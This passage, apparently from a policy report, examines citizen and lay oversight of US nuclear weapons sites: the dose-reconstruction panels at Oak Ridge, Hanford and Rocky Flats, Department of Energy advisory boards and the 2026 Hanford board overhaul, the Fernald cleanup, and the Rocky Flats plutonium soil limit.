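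According to the panel, the contractors agreed to every change a majority of members wanted. Outside scientists also reviewed the drafts. For the drafts on iodine, the state chose five of these reviewers and the department chose eight, including three from Lockheed Martin, a contractor at Oak Ridge.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

At Hanford the conflict of interest was more obvious, because Battelle, the contractor doing the dose reconstruction, also worked for the site. Officials responded by creating a Technical Steering Panel in 1988 to oversee and direct the research, according to *Management of HEDR Activities*, part of the National Academies' review of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction project. The authority to direct the contractor gave this panel more formal power than most lay bodies have.

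The Technical Steering Panel's members were mostly specialists in subjects such as meteorology, epidemiology and cultural anthropology. Oregon and Washington appointed technical members, Native American tribes nominated cultural and technical experts, and one individual represented the public, according to Pacific Northwest Laboratory, the Battelle laboratory that did the research. The subcommittee on releases, whose work was closest to the plant's operating secrets, had seven members, each with a technical specialty listed in the panel's *Source Term Subcommittee*. John Till, a former submarine officer and nuclear engineer, chaired the full panel until 1994. The Nez Perce Tribe later honored him for including Native Americans in the project, according to *John E. Till Curriculum Vitae* (2025), published by his own firm, Risk Assessment Corporation.

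Declassification at Hanford is unusually well documented. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Declassifications requested by the Technical Steering Panel of Hanford documents produced 1944--1960* lists 1,429 documents on the classified list in 1990 that the panel or the public thought might be useful. The department declassified 492 of them, about a third, at the request of the panel or the public. Officials had already declassified another 506 by the time of the count and released 105 more for other programs. The remaining 326 stayed secret, some because the panel judged them irrelevant and others for reasons given in the appendixes.

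This is stronger evidence of influence than anything from Oak Ridge, because the laboratory itself credited the requests. The release of documents was slow, though. Geranios reported for the Associated Press, in *Hanford Panel Frustrated By Slow Release Of Data*, that at the panel's last meeting, in December 1995, chairwoman Mary Lou Blazek called declassification "an ongoing battle" and said the study still needed about 300 documents. A local Department of Energy official blamed budget cuts for the delay. By then the study had cost $27 million over seven years, and the estimates of individual doses were still about a year away. The panel dissolved at the end of the month, and the three affected states and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took over.

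The panel's biggest effect may have come in July 1990. The day before the panel published a report on the doses, Energy Secretary James Watkins acknowledged that Hanford's iodine could have made people ill. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tells of ’40s Radiation in Northwest* (1990) called this the first official acknowledgment of a possible effect on health. Five years earlier, the site's radiological safety officer had dismissed the farmers' worries.

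Continuing declassification made people near Hanford more worried about their health, according to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*. Their worry was reasonable, because the documents showed larger radioactive releases than officials had admitted. At an open meeting in Richland, the town next to Hanford, people told reviewers that they thought the department was still hiding releases. The reviewers checked and reported in the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* that some stack and weather measurements were missing, but that they found no gaps in the daily operating logs. Thousands of residents sued the companies that had run Hanford, and the litigation ended in 2015 with modest settlements for some of them.

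Colorado ran a similar project for Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, where residents later argued over how much plutonium the Energy Department could leave in the soil. As in Tennessee, the state health department led the work, which included a dose reconstruction and a review of toxic materials. Several Oak Ridge panel members also worked on Rocky Flats, according to their biographies. Norma Morin directed Colorado's project and sat on the Oak Ridge panel. James Smith of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sat on both the Oak Ridge and Rocky Flats panels. Paul Voillequé, who chaired the Oak Ridge panel for most of its second phase, had worked on the Rocky Flats reconstruction since 1990. Owen Hoffman served on an oversight committee for Rocky Flats and on the Oak Ridge panel until 1994, and his firm then did much of the technical work on iodine at Oak Ridge.

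The experts checking one study had often worked on another. Few people knew how to do this work, so some overlap was hard to avoid, and members could bring lessons from one site to the next. But it gave residents another reason to want to see the documents.

### A committee appointed by the president

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate reports that the government had funded unethical experiments decades earlier. According to the committee, all 14 members were private citizens. Thirteen were experts in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law, and one represented the general public. The American Institute of Physics reported that Clinton met them at their first meeting that April and urged them to "tell the full story to the American public".

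The committee also examined secret releases such as the Green Run. It had advantages over the site panels because the president had created it, O'Leary wanted the history made public, and its final report went to the heads of eight departments and agencies, including Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. According to a publisher's summary of the final report (1996), the committee reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents that had been classified or otherwise unavailable. It therefore gained access mainly through declassification. The report's footnotes cite a once-secret transcript of a 1952 Pentagon meeting on chemical warfare and minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers, both stamped as declassified in 1994. The committee finished in October 1995, deposited its records in the National Archives and put material online.

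Some of these documents showed why officials had kept secrets. In 1947 an acting medical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's predecessor, proposed treating medical papers as unclassified only if they would not cause "mass hysteria" or lead to claims against the commission. Public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical research before its release until at least April 1949. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments noted that some officials may have believed that bad publicity could itself threaten national security. Still, the documents were written evidence that some officials had used secrecy to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, as Hanford's neighbors had suspected.

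The committee reported that officials had made several hundred secret releases between 1944 and the 1960s. It found no evidence that they had done so to study the effects on communities, and it thought routine operations had often exposed people to far greater risk. It was more worried about the damage to trust. It gave a "qualified yes" to the question of whether something like the Green Run could happen again, because officials could still invoke national security to avoid public environmental review.

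This committee got documents released much faster than the Hanford panel did, but it is weak evidence for lay oversight in particular. Only one member represented the general public, and the committee's success probably came mostly from the president's order and from an energy secretary who already favored openness.

### Can the public check a study based on secret records?

Suppose a cleared scientist reads a secret log, calculates that a plant's releases were harmless, and publishes only the result. Neither her neighbors nor other scientists can tell whether she misread the log. Adding a cleared lay member doesn't help, because that member must keep the log secret too. The problem remains even when everyone is honest, because scientists make mistakes and rely on others to find them.

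NIOSH (1995), the federal institute that studies workplace hazards, took this objection seriously enough to refuse classified data. It was planning a study of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood-forming organs, at the K-25 plant in Oak Ridge, where more than 65 workers had developed the disease. Plant staff told the institute that some of the chemical and radiological information was classified, including some on suspected causes of the disease. The institute could probably have arranged to see it, because a 1990 agreement gave cleared health researchers access to Department of Energy facilities, partly so that the department would stop studying its own workers. But the institute's policy was to do its research openly, and it noted that earlier studies had been heavily criticized because outsiders could not confirm their sources.

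The institute's letter to the plant asked the department to declassify all data on worker exposure or, if that was impossible, to replace the names of secret compounds and processes with codes. Codes could work reasonably well for a study of workers, because an epidemiologist can test whether people exposed to "compound A" get more myeloma without knowing what it is. But other scientists could not compare the result with what they already know about the chemical, and the workers would not learn what had made them ill. Codes would work much worse for a dose reconstruction, because the researcher has to know what a substance is to work out how it travels and how toxic it is.

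The Oak Ridge panel used its cleared members to find out what to ask for, and based its final reports only on material that anyone could read. This meets the objection fairly well, as far as the published evidence goes. A critic who doubts the mercury estimate can consult the study's documents, which the Tennessee health department planned to keep in Nashville and open to the public on request.

It does not fully answer the objection, because the public still can't check which documents the panel chose to request. Cleared members picked the items at Oak Ridge, and the Hanford panel helped decide that some of the 326 unreleased documents were irrelevant. Independent checks, such as the review that found no gaps in Hanford's operating logs, help a little.

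The approach also depended on the department agreeing to release the documents within a few years. The Oak Ridge panel finished its first phase in 1993 with gaps in its reports and had to wait until 1997 for some of the missing names. If the department had refused, the classified supplement would have looked much better, since a future cleared reviewer could at least have checked it. The board that later reviewed dose estimates for nuclear workers' compensation claims faced a similar choice. Waiting to publish everything makes sense when officials will release a secret in three years, but if they intend to keep it for fifty, waiting would leave the neighbors with no study during their lifetimes.

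The panel found that records, even released ones, were sometimes lost when contractors changed, because the people who knew what was in the boxes left. It asked the department to keep an indexed copy of everything the studies had used in one secure place, so that later critics could check the work.

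## Citizen boards at nuclear weapons sites: remit, information and appointment

The health-study panels examined material that had already escaped from the weapons plants, and they dissolved when their studies ended. A great deal of waste was still in the ground, in tanks and in old buildings, and the Department of Energy expected the cleanup to take decades. In the 1990s it set up citizen bodies called site-specific advisory boards to advise it on that work, and eight of them remain.

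According to *Advice*, Weeks's study for Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States had made nuclear weapons for 40 years at facilities in 30 states without managing the waste effectively. Few people outside the sites paid attention until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 raised concerns about several Energy Department reactors of somewhat similar design. In 1989 Energy Secretary James Watkins released a five-year cleanup plan and promised to work more closely with states and the public. By 1994 the department was spending more than $6 billion a year on cleanup, roughly the entire budget of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and one senator called the program "a grand and glorious mess".

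Residents had good reasons to distrust the department. After years of official assurances, many communities learned in the 1980s that weapons plants had been contaminating their drinking water. Officials later admitted they had knowingly agreed to unrealistic cleanup schedules to keep producing weapons and avoid prosecution. Citizens could speak at hearings, but they had trouble getting information and could not tell whether their comments affected anything.

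Several reviews of the program recommended local advisory boards. In *U.S. DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board*, Borak, Gilliland and colleagues report that Department of Energy staff trace the boards to work in the early 1990s at the Keystone Center, a nonprofit that brings opposing parties together. The department then chartered a dozen boards at some of its largest and most polluted sites.

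The department had two motives. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary wanted it to be more open. It also needed residents and states to accept a workable list of priorities, because opponents had already used lawsuits and lobbying to change its plans. Weeks thought the second motive obliged the department to show that it was not simply manufacturing consent. A manager who wants a board's endorsement has less reason to show it the weak points of a plan than one who wants its criticism.

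### One charter for eight boards

The local boards are legally chapters of a single committee, the Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board. The Department of Energy's *EM Site-Specific Advisory Board* page lists eight: Hanford, Idaho, Nevada, Northern New Mexico, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River. Boards at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Fernald in Ohio ended after the department finished cleaning up those sites. The Nevada board now wonders whether it will continue after restoration work there ends.

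The single charter makes the boards easy to manage from Washington, because the Department of Energy can change the rules for all eight by rewriting one four-page document, which it must renew every two years. It did so in the *Advisory Board Charter* (2026), which it filed with Congress on 31 March 2026. The version this replaced, the *Advisory Board Charter* of April 2024, was more generous.

| | 2024 charter | 2026 charter |
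|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost per year | $4.2 million | $2.9 million |
| Federal staff | 8 full-time equivalents | 4 full-time equivalents |
| Members | about 200 | about 160 |
| Who should sit | People from affected communities, with a full range of viewpoints including environmental and civic groups, labor, and local and tribal government | Mostly people who live or work near the sites, with "a balance of community viewpoints" |
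| Continuity | Staggered terms, so that about a third of members stay on | No such rule |
| Longest service | Six years, with rare exceptions | Six years, with rare exceptions |

Members are unpaid. The 2026 budget averages about $360,000 per board and includes $89,000 across all boards for members' travel and other reimbursements, or a little over $550 per member.

Because no statute requires the boards, the department had to explain why they were essential to its business. It wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that the boards help it meet public participation requirements in the two main federal laws on hazardous waste, in six cleanup agreements with state and federal agencies, and in legal settlements in Ohio and New Mexico. It added that it had no other viable way to get recommendations from unpaid community representatives, and that getting similar advice through grants would cost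 taxpayers more.

These reasons probably protected the boards while other committees were being cut. The site boards survived President Trump's 2019 cuts to advisory committees, according to the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor. His second administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 committees, according to *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026, NPR). The department also closed its Environmental Management Advisory Board, which had given it expert advice on cleanup for 30 years. Exchange Monitor's *Administration not renewing nuclear cleanup advisory board* quoted the email telling members of the decision, and a department spokesperson would not explain the decision.

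The lay boards outlived the expert board that advised the same office. The department can cite the site boards when a regulator asks how it has involved the public, and a panel of cleanup specialists is less useful for that purpose. The lay boards' survival therefore does not show that the department prefers lay advice.

### Cleanup, but not current weapons work

Under the 2026 charter, a board may advise on any activity of the department's cleanup office, such as environmental restoration, waste disposal, surplus buildings, future land use and budget priorities. It advises at the request of the head of that office or a site manager. In practice, boards have addressed a fairly wide range of subjects. Over three decades, for example, the Hanford board sent letters about missed deadlines, worker protection and traffic safety.

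The wording on nuclear materials became less specific and was then dropped. A 2013 version, described by the Department of Energy (2013), covered the "disposition of non-stockpile nuclear materials", meaning those outside the weapons stockpile. The 2024 charter referred simply to nuclear materials and also let the department ask for advice on risk assessments. Neither subject appears in the 2026 list. That list only gives examples, so a site manager could still ask a board about leftover plutonium, but members who want to raise it themselves now have less support in the wording.

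The firmer limit is that the charter covers only the cleanup office. Weeks noted that boards at sites with continuing military work could advise on cleanup but not on current production. They had no authority even to discuss the burial of new waste near the old waste they were advising on, although for people living downstream the two differ mainly in which office pays for them.

The Pantex plant, near Amarillo, Texas, is the clearest example because workers there assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. It received a board in the 1990s. Under the rule Weeks described, members could advise on soil and groundwater that past work had polluted, but not on how crews were handling warheads at the time or how many they should handle. A neighbor worried about an accident would have wanted to ask about those things. Pantex is not among the eight sites with boards today.

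Narrowing the boards' agenda did not prevent disputes over the weapons work itself. Research for the department in 1998–99 found that boards at sites with military missions were more likely to disagree about their purpose, with members splitting into supporters and critics of the weapons work. Job cuts deepened the disagreement. The department was eliminating thousands of positions, so local officials had a strong incentive to help their site keep its contracts and win new ones. Some observers said at the time that boosters had captured the boards at active sites. Board members replied that they gave the department tough advice, though some admitted that they looked too supportive.

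The slides that the boards prepared for their spring 2026 meeting show the same pull (Department of Energy, 2026). Savannah River's board listed a recommendation to reactivate H-Canyon, a chemical plant that can recover uranium for new reactor fuel. Paducah's board supported rapid cleanup alongside reindustrialization. The Portsmouth board, in Ohio, publicly commended the department for keeping its promises and asked it to help pay for planning roads, housing and hospitals, because investors are building a power station and an AI data center at the site. The Idaho board's list of "accomplishments" consisted of the site's own milestones, such as demolishing a Navy reactor prototype and shipping waste to New Mexico.

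Residents are entitled to want jobs, and a board that reflects its town will often say so. But a board that hopes the department will bring in new industry is poorly placed to press the department for records it does not want to release.

### What members can see

The department promises the boards that it will keep them informed about key issues and upcoming decisions, ask for advice well before its deadlines, respond to every recommendation, and pay for administrative and technical support. Members learn about the sites mainly through briefings and tours. In 2025 Hanford members toured a full mockup of a new system for removing radioactive cesium from tank waste, and heard how workers' comments on the existing system had led to changes. They also watched an emergency exercise that simulated a commercial aircraft crashing into a group of waste tanks. Nevada members watched technicians X-ray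 waste containers, and went to New York to watch department staff evaluate a facility.

These visits let laypeople check some things for themselves. A retired electrician can tell whether an emergency room is running smoothly, and can ask an operator a question that no manager has prepared for. But the department chooses the stops, and visitors see only how a place works that day.

Board chairs also meet senior officials twice a year. The Department of Energy's April agenda, *EM Site-Specific Advisory Board Chairs Meeting* (2026), gave them 45 minutes with the cleanup office's second-ranking official, including questions, and another 45 minutes on the budget. All eight boards shared one hour for their own reports.

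The information the boards receive is not classified. Neither the 2024 charter nor the 2026 charter provides for giving members security clearances, and the 2026 charter adds that members need no expertise. Some members may hold clearances through their jobs, since contractors' employees and union workers may serve, but those clearances would not give the board access to classified files. The site boards rely almost entirely on public documents, supplemented by guided visits.

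This route works better for cleanup than it would for weapons production, because waste volumes, groundwater readings and budgets are mostly unclassified and state regulators receive many of the same figures. The more common difficulty is getting unflattering information in time to use it. The department has some reason to hold drafts back, since giving them to a board usually opens them to the public. The Hanford Advisory Board's *HAB Consensus Advice #324* (2026) has an attached survey of about ten people, one of whom wrote that the whole weapons complex rewards good news, so the public hears little about what goes wrong. That is one anonymous opinion, but the board's letter also reported that the agencies' own annual survey had found very low trust that public input affects their decisions.

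### The Hanford tank-waste contract

The Hanford board complained that it had lacked key documents on a contract to treat some of the site's radioactive waste. The waste, 56 million gallons in 177 aging underground tanks, is Hanford's costliest problem. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy tried to have a private company, BNFL, finance and build a plant to turn some of it into glass. The contract price was $6.9 billion, but by 2000 the company's estimate had reached $15.2 billion, and the department ended the deal.

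A security clearance would have done little for the board here, because the price of turning waste into glass is not a weapons secret. Papers setting out BNFL's costs and assumptions would have helped, but firms normally treat these as confidential and officials guard them during negotiations. The board could have heard some of this information in a closed meeting if BNFL and the department had agreed.

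The members might not have spotted the problem, since the department's own staff had the documents and signed anyway. But residents did not need to understand the chemistry to ask who would pay if the estimate doubled. A board with an independent technical reviewer, who was bound to confidentiality but could report that the price depended on optimistic assumptions, would have had a better chance of spotting the problem than a board that had to wait for the public version.

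After a long delay, a different plant began turning tank waste into glass in October 2025. By mid-August 2026 it had treated 185,000 gallons, according to *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board* (Frost, 2026), an interview with the radio reporter Anna King. That is about a third of one percent of the total.

### Who picks the members and the agenda

The department controls the boards mainly through two officials. The head of the cleanup office appoints and can remove members, and the Designated Federal Officer controls meetings and agendas. Subcommittees also need that officer's consent. They can draft advice for the full board but cannot send it directly to the department.

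Officials can also weaken a board, even unintentionally, by leaving its seats empty. In 2017 the Hanford board did not meet from early June into the autumn because Energy Department headquarters had not approved the terms of half its members, according to NWPB's *Hanford Advisory Board Cools Heels Waiting For Energy Department* (2017). Members feared they were missing their chance to comment on the site's budget and on a plan to fill a large tunnel with grout. In April 2021 Savannah River's board had seven of a possible 25 members, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Environmental Advisory Boards for EM Report Trouble Securing New Members* (2021). A department official blamed the change of presidential administration.

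The problem returned in 2025. King said that the department had approved no new Hanford members since October 1, 2024. Some continuing members were also waiting, and could take part in discussions but not in decisions. Oregon's state energy department agreed to the board's February 2026 advice on public involvement, but noted that the consensus left out members whose paperwork was late. At the chairs' meeting in late April, the board's leader, Susan Coleman, warned that every remaining member's term was subject to the same process. "On Oct. 1 we won't have a board," she said (Beaver 2026, *Hanford advisory group warns membership delays may jeopardize its work*). Kelly Snyder, the federal officer for the boards, replied that the reviews were taking longer and that confirmations were coming for Hanford and Savannah River. Oak Ridge had received four new members in March.

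Appointments have been delayed under both parties, which suggests that slow paperwork explains much of the problem. Whatever the cause, members who don't know whether they will still have a seat in a few months are unlikely to start a long inquiry.

### The Hanford restructuring of August 2026

Hanford's board was unlike the other seven. It had 38 seats, 28 for particular interests and ten for the public at large, and about 70 members including alternates. The interests included the Yakama Nation and the Umatilla tribes, building and metal trades unions, counties and cities, a hospital, a college, two Oregon state bodies, and watchdog groups such as Hanford Challenge. The organizations nominated their own representatives. The board worked by consensus and advised the Department of Energy, the EPA and Washington State's Department of Ecology, which had signed the legally binding cleanup agreement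 for the site. All three agencies had to respond to its advice.

On August 12, 2026, at a board meeting in Richland, site manager Ray Geimer announced that this arrangement would end on October 1. The item was not on the agenda, according to Cary's *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The three agencies had jointly advertised for new members as recently as January.

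About 20 people will serve on the new board as individuals. Cary reported that 25 applications had gone to the White House, where officials would choose the members. Tribes may ask someone to apply for an ordinary seat or send a liaison, who can speak but not vote. According to Exchange Monitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move*, the department also gave notice that it was revoking a 2008 memorandum with the EPA and the state, so the board will advise only the department. Geimer wrote that the three agencies had tried for months to agree on revisions to the memorandum without success, and that the department was open to negotiating a new one.

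The Department of Energy justified the new model in *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) by saying it would match the other seven boards, involve more people who live close to Hanford, and ensure compliance with the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the charter. In OPB's *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* (2026), a spokesperson said that members would bring their own experience instead of representing an organization.

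Some of these arguments are fair. The other boards do work this way, and residents who don't represent an organization can now apply for about 20 seats instead of ten. The board's charter has it report to the department's cleanup office, so its role advising two other agencies always depended on the separate memorandum. The legal argument for abolishing the organizations' seats is weaker. The Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints and does not forbid members who represent a group, and Hanford's board had operated under it for more than 30 years. The charter now favors individual community representatives, but the department wrote it.

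Coleman supported the change, and her reasons deserve more weight than the press release because she had led the board. She told Cary that consensus could be limiting. The department wants to turn more tank waste into grout, a concrete-like material, instead of glass. Some members refused to support this, so the board gave no advice on one of the most important decisions at the site. She also said that some people had declined a second term because interest groups dominated. But the department could have dealt with deadlock by letting the board vote and publish dissents. Instead, it removed the organizations whose members disagreed, while the state was opposing one of its main grouting projects.

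Critics thought that was the purpose. Nikolas Peterson, who directs Hanford Challenge, said the Department of Energy had "wiped out the voices that hold them accountable". Washington's Department of Ecology objected to years of "decide-announce-defend" decisions and asked the Department of Energy to reconsider. Rose Ferri, who represented the Yakama Nation, said she was stunned. Gerry Pollet, a state legislator who runs another watchdog group, called the offer to tribes "highly disrespectful" of sovereign nations.

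The loss of knowledge is easier to judge than anyone's motives. The department had pushed for term limits since 2012 and broadly enforced them from 2022, which removed members who had followed the site for years and did much of the drafting. King said longtime members knew where waste was buried, who had made which decisions and what the board had already examined. A watchdog group also has staff, files and workers who call it when something goes wrong, while an individual appointee starts with what the department tells her. On a board that depends on public documents, members notice omissions from briefings mainly through this kind of outside knowledge.

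Journalists may also lose a source of information. King said reporters had often first learned of problems at Hanford from board meetings, where agency officials answered members' questions. She also said the department now leaves many press requests unanswered and rarely invites reporters to the site. Susan Leckband, who helped lead the board for nearly two decades, doubted that members would ask hard questions in future, or that officials would answer them.

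By the usual definition, the new board will be more of a lay body than the old one, which included state officials and professional advocates. It will also probably be weaker, because the old board's members who could embarrass the department had an independent base, and their organizations could replace them without federal approval.

The emphasis on people who live close to Hanford could also weaken support for the department. Weeks described a "halo effect" in which people near weapons sites accept nuclear work more readily than people farther away, partly because they know the site and benefit from its jobs. She gave the example of a waste incinerator planned for the Idaho laboratory, which met little opposition nearby but was canceled by the department after heated protests in Jackson, Wyoming, 150 miles away. Portland is downstream of Hanford on the Columbia River. Pollet similarly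 predicted that a handpicked board would lead the department into decisions that courts or elected officials would then block.

He wants Washington State to set up its own board and have the department pay for it. The state had a Hanford board before the federal one replaced it. Tennessee's health panel at Oak Ridge was similarly funded by the federal government and controlled by the state. A state board would fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so no federal officer would approve its agenda. It would have no right to federal documents beyond those the state can obtain, though the state can obtain many as a regulator.

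The new membership rules took effect on October 1, 2026. The names of the new members were still unknown in August, and the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards* page lists no announcement of them through November 3. That day, the department said that Tim Walsh, who heads its cleanup office, would join a virtual meeting of the board chairs on November 10 to maintain its "commitment to listen to and engage with communities".

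## What the nuclear site boards changed

The Department of Energy had Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluate its site boards in three rounds between 1996 and 2003. The evaluators depended on the department, whose dealings with the public they were judging, but they still published some unflattering results. Their studies are the broadest evidence about the boards, but they mostly recorded what participants thought. Particular cases, such as the plutonium limit at Rocky Flats, better show what a board could change.

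### Surveys, site visits and interviews

*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Local Site-Specific Advisory Boards* (Bradbury and Branch 1999) reports that a steering committee of board members and department officials agreed in 1995 on six goals for the boards. The laboratory broke each goal into specific statements and surveyed people on them in 1996 and 1997. Weeks describes two questionnaires. The longer one went to board members and to the officials and contractors who worked closely with them. The shorter one, which left out questions about how the boards ran themselves, went to headquarters staff and to members of the public who had attended meetings.

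Under thresholds the department set, the boards were succeeding on a point if at least 66 percent of respondents agreed with the statement about it. A result from 50 to 65 percent was an "area for improvement", and anything lower was an "area for concern".

The boards did reasonably well on process, such as getting residents and officials to deliberate together, but worse on results. Only bare majorities of respondents thought the boards were improving the department's actions or raising public trust in it. Most did not believe the department considered the boards' advice carefully. Few people outside the boards knew much about them.

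The finding about careful consideration is the most damaging because the respondents had reasons to answer favorably. Many of the officials were describing their own conduct, and the members had given up their evenings to the work. But the answers are still opinions, and a member may think a manager ignored a letter that in fact changed his mind, or credit the letter with a decision the manager had already made.

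Scores varied widely between boards, and in 1998 the department asked the laboratory to find out why. Bradbury and Branch reported on nine boards after visits of three to five days, during which researchers watched meetings, read minutes and interviewed members for about an hour each. They told readers not to use the study to single out any board for praise or criticism. They traced the differences to six factors:

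- the community's history, and whether the site still had a military mission
- how well the members reflected local opinion
- whether members agreed on the board's purpose and on seeking consensus
- how the board ran itself, including its leaders and facilitators
- its contact with the wider public
- how seriously the department and the regulators took it

These factors are plausible, but the method can't show which mattered most, or whether well-run boards got more from the department than badly run ones. The researchers also left out Fernald, in Ohio, the board with the most famous success, because they could not fit it into their schedule.

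The third evaluation, Bradbury, Branch and Malone's *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (2003), covered seven sites studied in the first half of 2002, including Fernald. The researchers asked people whether the Department of Energy disclosed information openly, what issues it addressed, how it made decisions, what its relationships with residents were like, and whether anyone could hold it to its promises. People said that everything else depended on disclosure. When the department began withholding something it had routinely released, many residents concluded that it was no longer committed to involving them at all.

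Respondents valued the boards. Site managers came and went, so board members were often the ones who remembered what the department had promised. But many respondents doubted that headquarters still cared, since it had just reviewed the whole cleanup program and proposed faster schedules without first consulting the boards. Savannah River was an exception, perhaps because the researchers went there before these changes. Some respondents warned that residents would look for other ways to influence or oppose the department. These criticisms remained in the researchers' report after officials at headquarters and at each site reviewed it before publication.

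None of the three studies could establish what would have happened without the boards. The obvious starting point was a list of every recommendation and the department's response, but a close observer at the department told Weeks that the department kept no such record for the weapons complex as a whole. The Defense Department, which had more than 300 similar boards at military bases, reported to Congress each year on their activities and spending, but in 1998 it was not yet counting accepted recommendations either.

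### The $3 billion saving at Fernald

Without a full record, officials cited individual successes. Weeks lists three recommendations that the department adopted, with its estimates of the savings:

| Site | What the board recommended | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fernald, Ohio | A faster cleanup to a less strict, industrial standard, with low-level radioactive waste buried on site | $3 billion |
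| Sandia, New Mexico | A new facility for storing, treating and containing hazardous waste | $10 million, and a year |
| Idaho | The most efficient and cost-effective way to treat contaminated groundwater | over $6 million |

Fernald accounts for more than 99 percent of the total. The Idaho entry is hard to attribute to the board, because every agency will say it prefers the most cost-effective method.

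The Fernald figure is the difference between what the department expected to spend and what a stricter cleanup would have cost, so it is a real saving only if Congress would have funded the stricter cleanup. The extra $3 billion for one of the smaller sites equaled about half a year's cleanup spending at all the sites combined, and Congress probably would not have provided all of it.

The cheaper plan also suited the department, which would have liked it even without a board, so Fernald is weak evidence that a board can pressure officials into reversing themselves. But the department's engineers could not agree on the neighbors' behalf to live next to buried waste. Residents who had worked through the arguments themselves were also less likely to sue.

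John Applegate, who chaired the Fernald board, thought it should focus on future land use. How clean the soil has to be depends on what people will do there, which depends on what the community wants. Weeks quotes him as saying that plans for houses will hardly work "if no one will live there". A board that spends its time adjusting excavation plans can miss the goals that most worry the public. His argument seems right for lay bodies generally. Residents know more than engineers about whether anyone will want to farm a former uranium plant, and they will bear the consequences of a wrong answer.

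Tuler (2019), in *Comment on FR Doc # 2019-24923*, a submission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributed Fernald's success to how the board was run. The chairs and agencies supported the members and gave them time to learn before asking for advice. Tuler, who had studied public participation at Fernald, noted that other boards under the same law performed much worse.

The board probably deserves credit for making a cheaper cleanup acceptable, and so for some of the $3 billion saved. Its share can't be estimated well, because the regulators, the contractor and Congress all had a part in the plan, and nobody recorded what officials would have done if the board had said no.

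### Plutonium in the soil at Rocky Flats

The citizen board at Rocky Flats, near Denver, wanted something the department did not want to give. Workers there had made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons for almost 40 years, and plutonium had contaminated the soil. By 2000, new development was within a mile of the site's boundary.

In June 1995 a working group on the site's future recommended, by consensus, that the department eventually clean the soil until only background radiation remained. The group knew that the technology did not exist yet and was willing to wait, even for generations. The citizen board endorsed the idea. According to Weeks, for plutonium this meant 0.04 picocuries per gram of soil. (A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie.)

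The following year the department, the Environmental Protection Agency and Colorado agreed that up to 651 picocuries per gram could remain, more than 16,000 times as much. In *The Bait-and-Switch Cleanup* (2005), LeRoy Moore, a consultant to a Boulder peace group who took part in the later negotiations, compares that limit with 200 for the Nevada Test Site, 34 for Hanford, 14 for Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and 10 for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California.

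Board members complained that the department had neither involved the public nor adequately explained its assumptions. They asked the department to pay for an independent scientific review. It resisted at first, then provided $500,000.

### From a dose to a soil limit

Regulators usually start with a radiation dose, measured in millirem. The agreed target at Rocky Flats was 15 millirem a year, a small fraction of the roughly 300 that an average American receives from natural sources. To turn this into a soil limit, scientists have to decide who will use the land and work out how much plutonium would get into that person's body. The main route is usually dust in the air. They then divide:

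soil limit = allowed yearly dose ÷ yearly dose from soil containing 1 picocurie per gram

As a simplified example with round numbers, suppose a woman living on the site breathes 8,000 cubic meters of air a year, each carrying 0.1 milligrams of dust from the soil. She inhales 0.8 grams of soil a year. If the soil contains 1 picocurie of plutonium per gram, she takes in 0.8 picocuries. If each picocurie delivers 0.3 millirem, her dose is 0.24 millirem, so a limit of 15 millirem allows about 62 picocuries per gram of soil.

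The limit depends heavily on the assumptions, even when every calculation is correct. If a grass fire strips the ground and doubles the dust, the limit falls to 31. If nobody lives on the site, and a worker breathes only a quarter as much of its air as the resident did, the limit rises to 250. If the regulators accept 30 millirem instead of 15, each of these figures doubles.

The board hired Risk Assessment Corporation (RAC), whose president, John Till, had earlier chaired the panel on Hanford's releases, and set up a separate panel to oversee the work. According to RAC's own summary, *Rocky Flats Soil Action Level Project*, the panel included technical specialists and people with no technical experience, drawn from public interest groups, local governments and the general public. Over 18 months in 1998 and 1999, the scientists and the panel considered seven scenarios for who might use the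 land, what a fire would do, and how long fences and legal restrictions would last. They left the cost of cleanup out of the calculation.

The scientists concluded that keeping the dose to 15 millirem a year would require a limit of about 35 picocuries per gram. Weeks and Moore both report this figure, but RAC's summary gives 10 for plutonium without explaining the difference. Either figure supports a limit much lower than 651.

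Dividing 15 by 35 gives about 0.43 millirem for each picocurie per gram, so soil at the 1996 limit of 651 would expose a person to about 280 millirem a year, nearly 19 times the target. The agencies could have arrived at 651 by allowing a higher dose, by assuming that people would spend less time on the land, or by using lower values for dust and for how much plutonium the body absorbs. Because these effects multiply, each of the three assumptions would need to be only a little over two and a half times looser than the reviewers'. The board's complaint about unexplained assumptions was important because a resident who knows only the final number can't tell whether she disagrees with the government about physics or about how much risk she should accept.

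Soil measurements are not weapons secrets, so the reviewers could publish their reasoning, and the panel could argue with them about it instead of having to take their word.

### The limit the agencies adopted

RAC delivered its recommendation in February 2000. The Department of Energy and the regulators did not formally reject it, but began a new round of talks. In 2001 Congress passed a law making Rocky Flats a future wildlife refuge and ruling out housing, according to the department. The agencies therefore no longer had to set the soil limit to protect a family living on the site, and chose to base it on a refuge worker instead.

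They adopted a revised agreement in June 2003 that allowed 50 picocuries per gram in the top three feet of soil. Between three and six feet, according to Moore, it allowed 1,000, and up to 6,000 in small areas. It set no limit below six feet.

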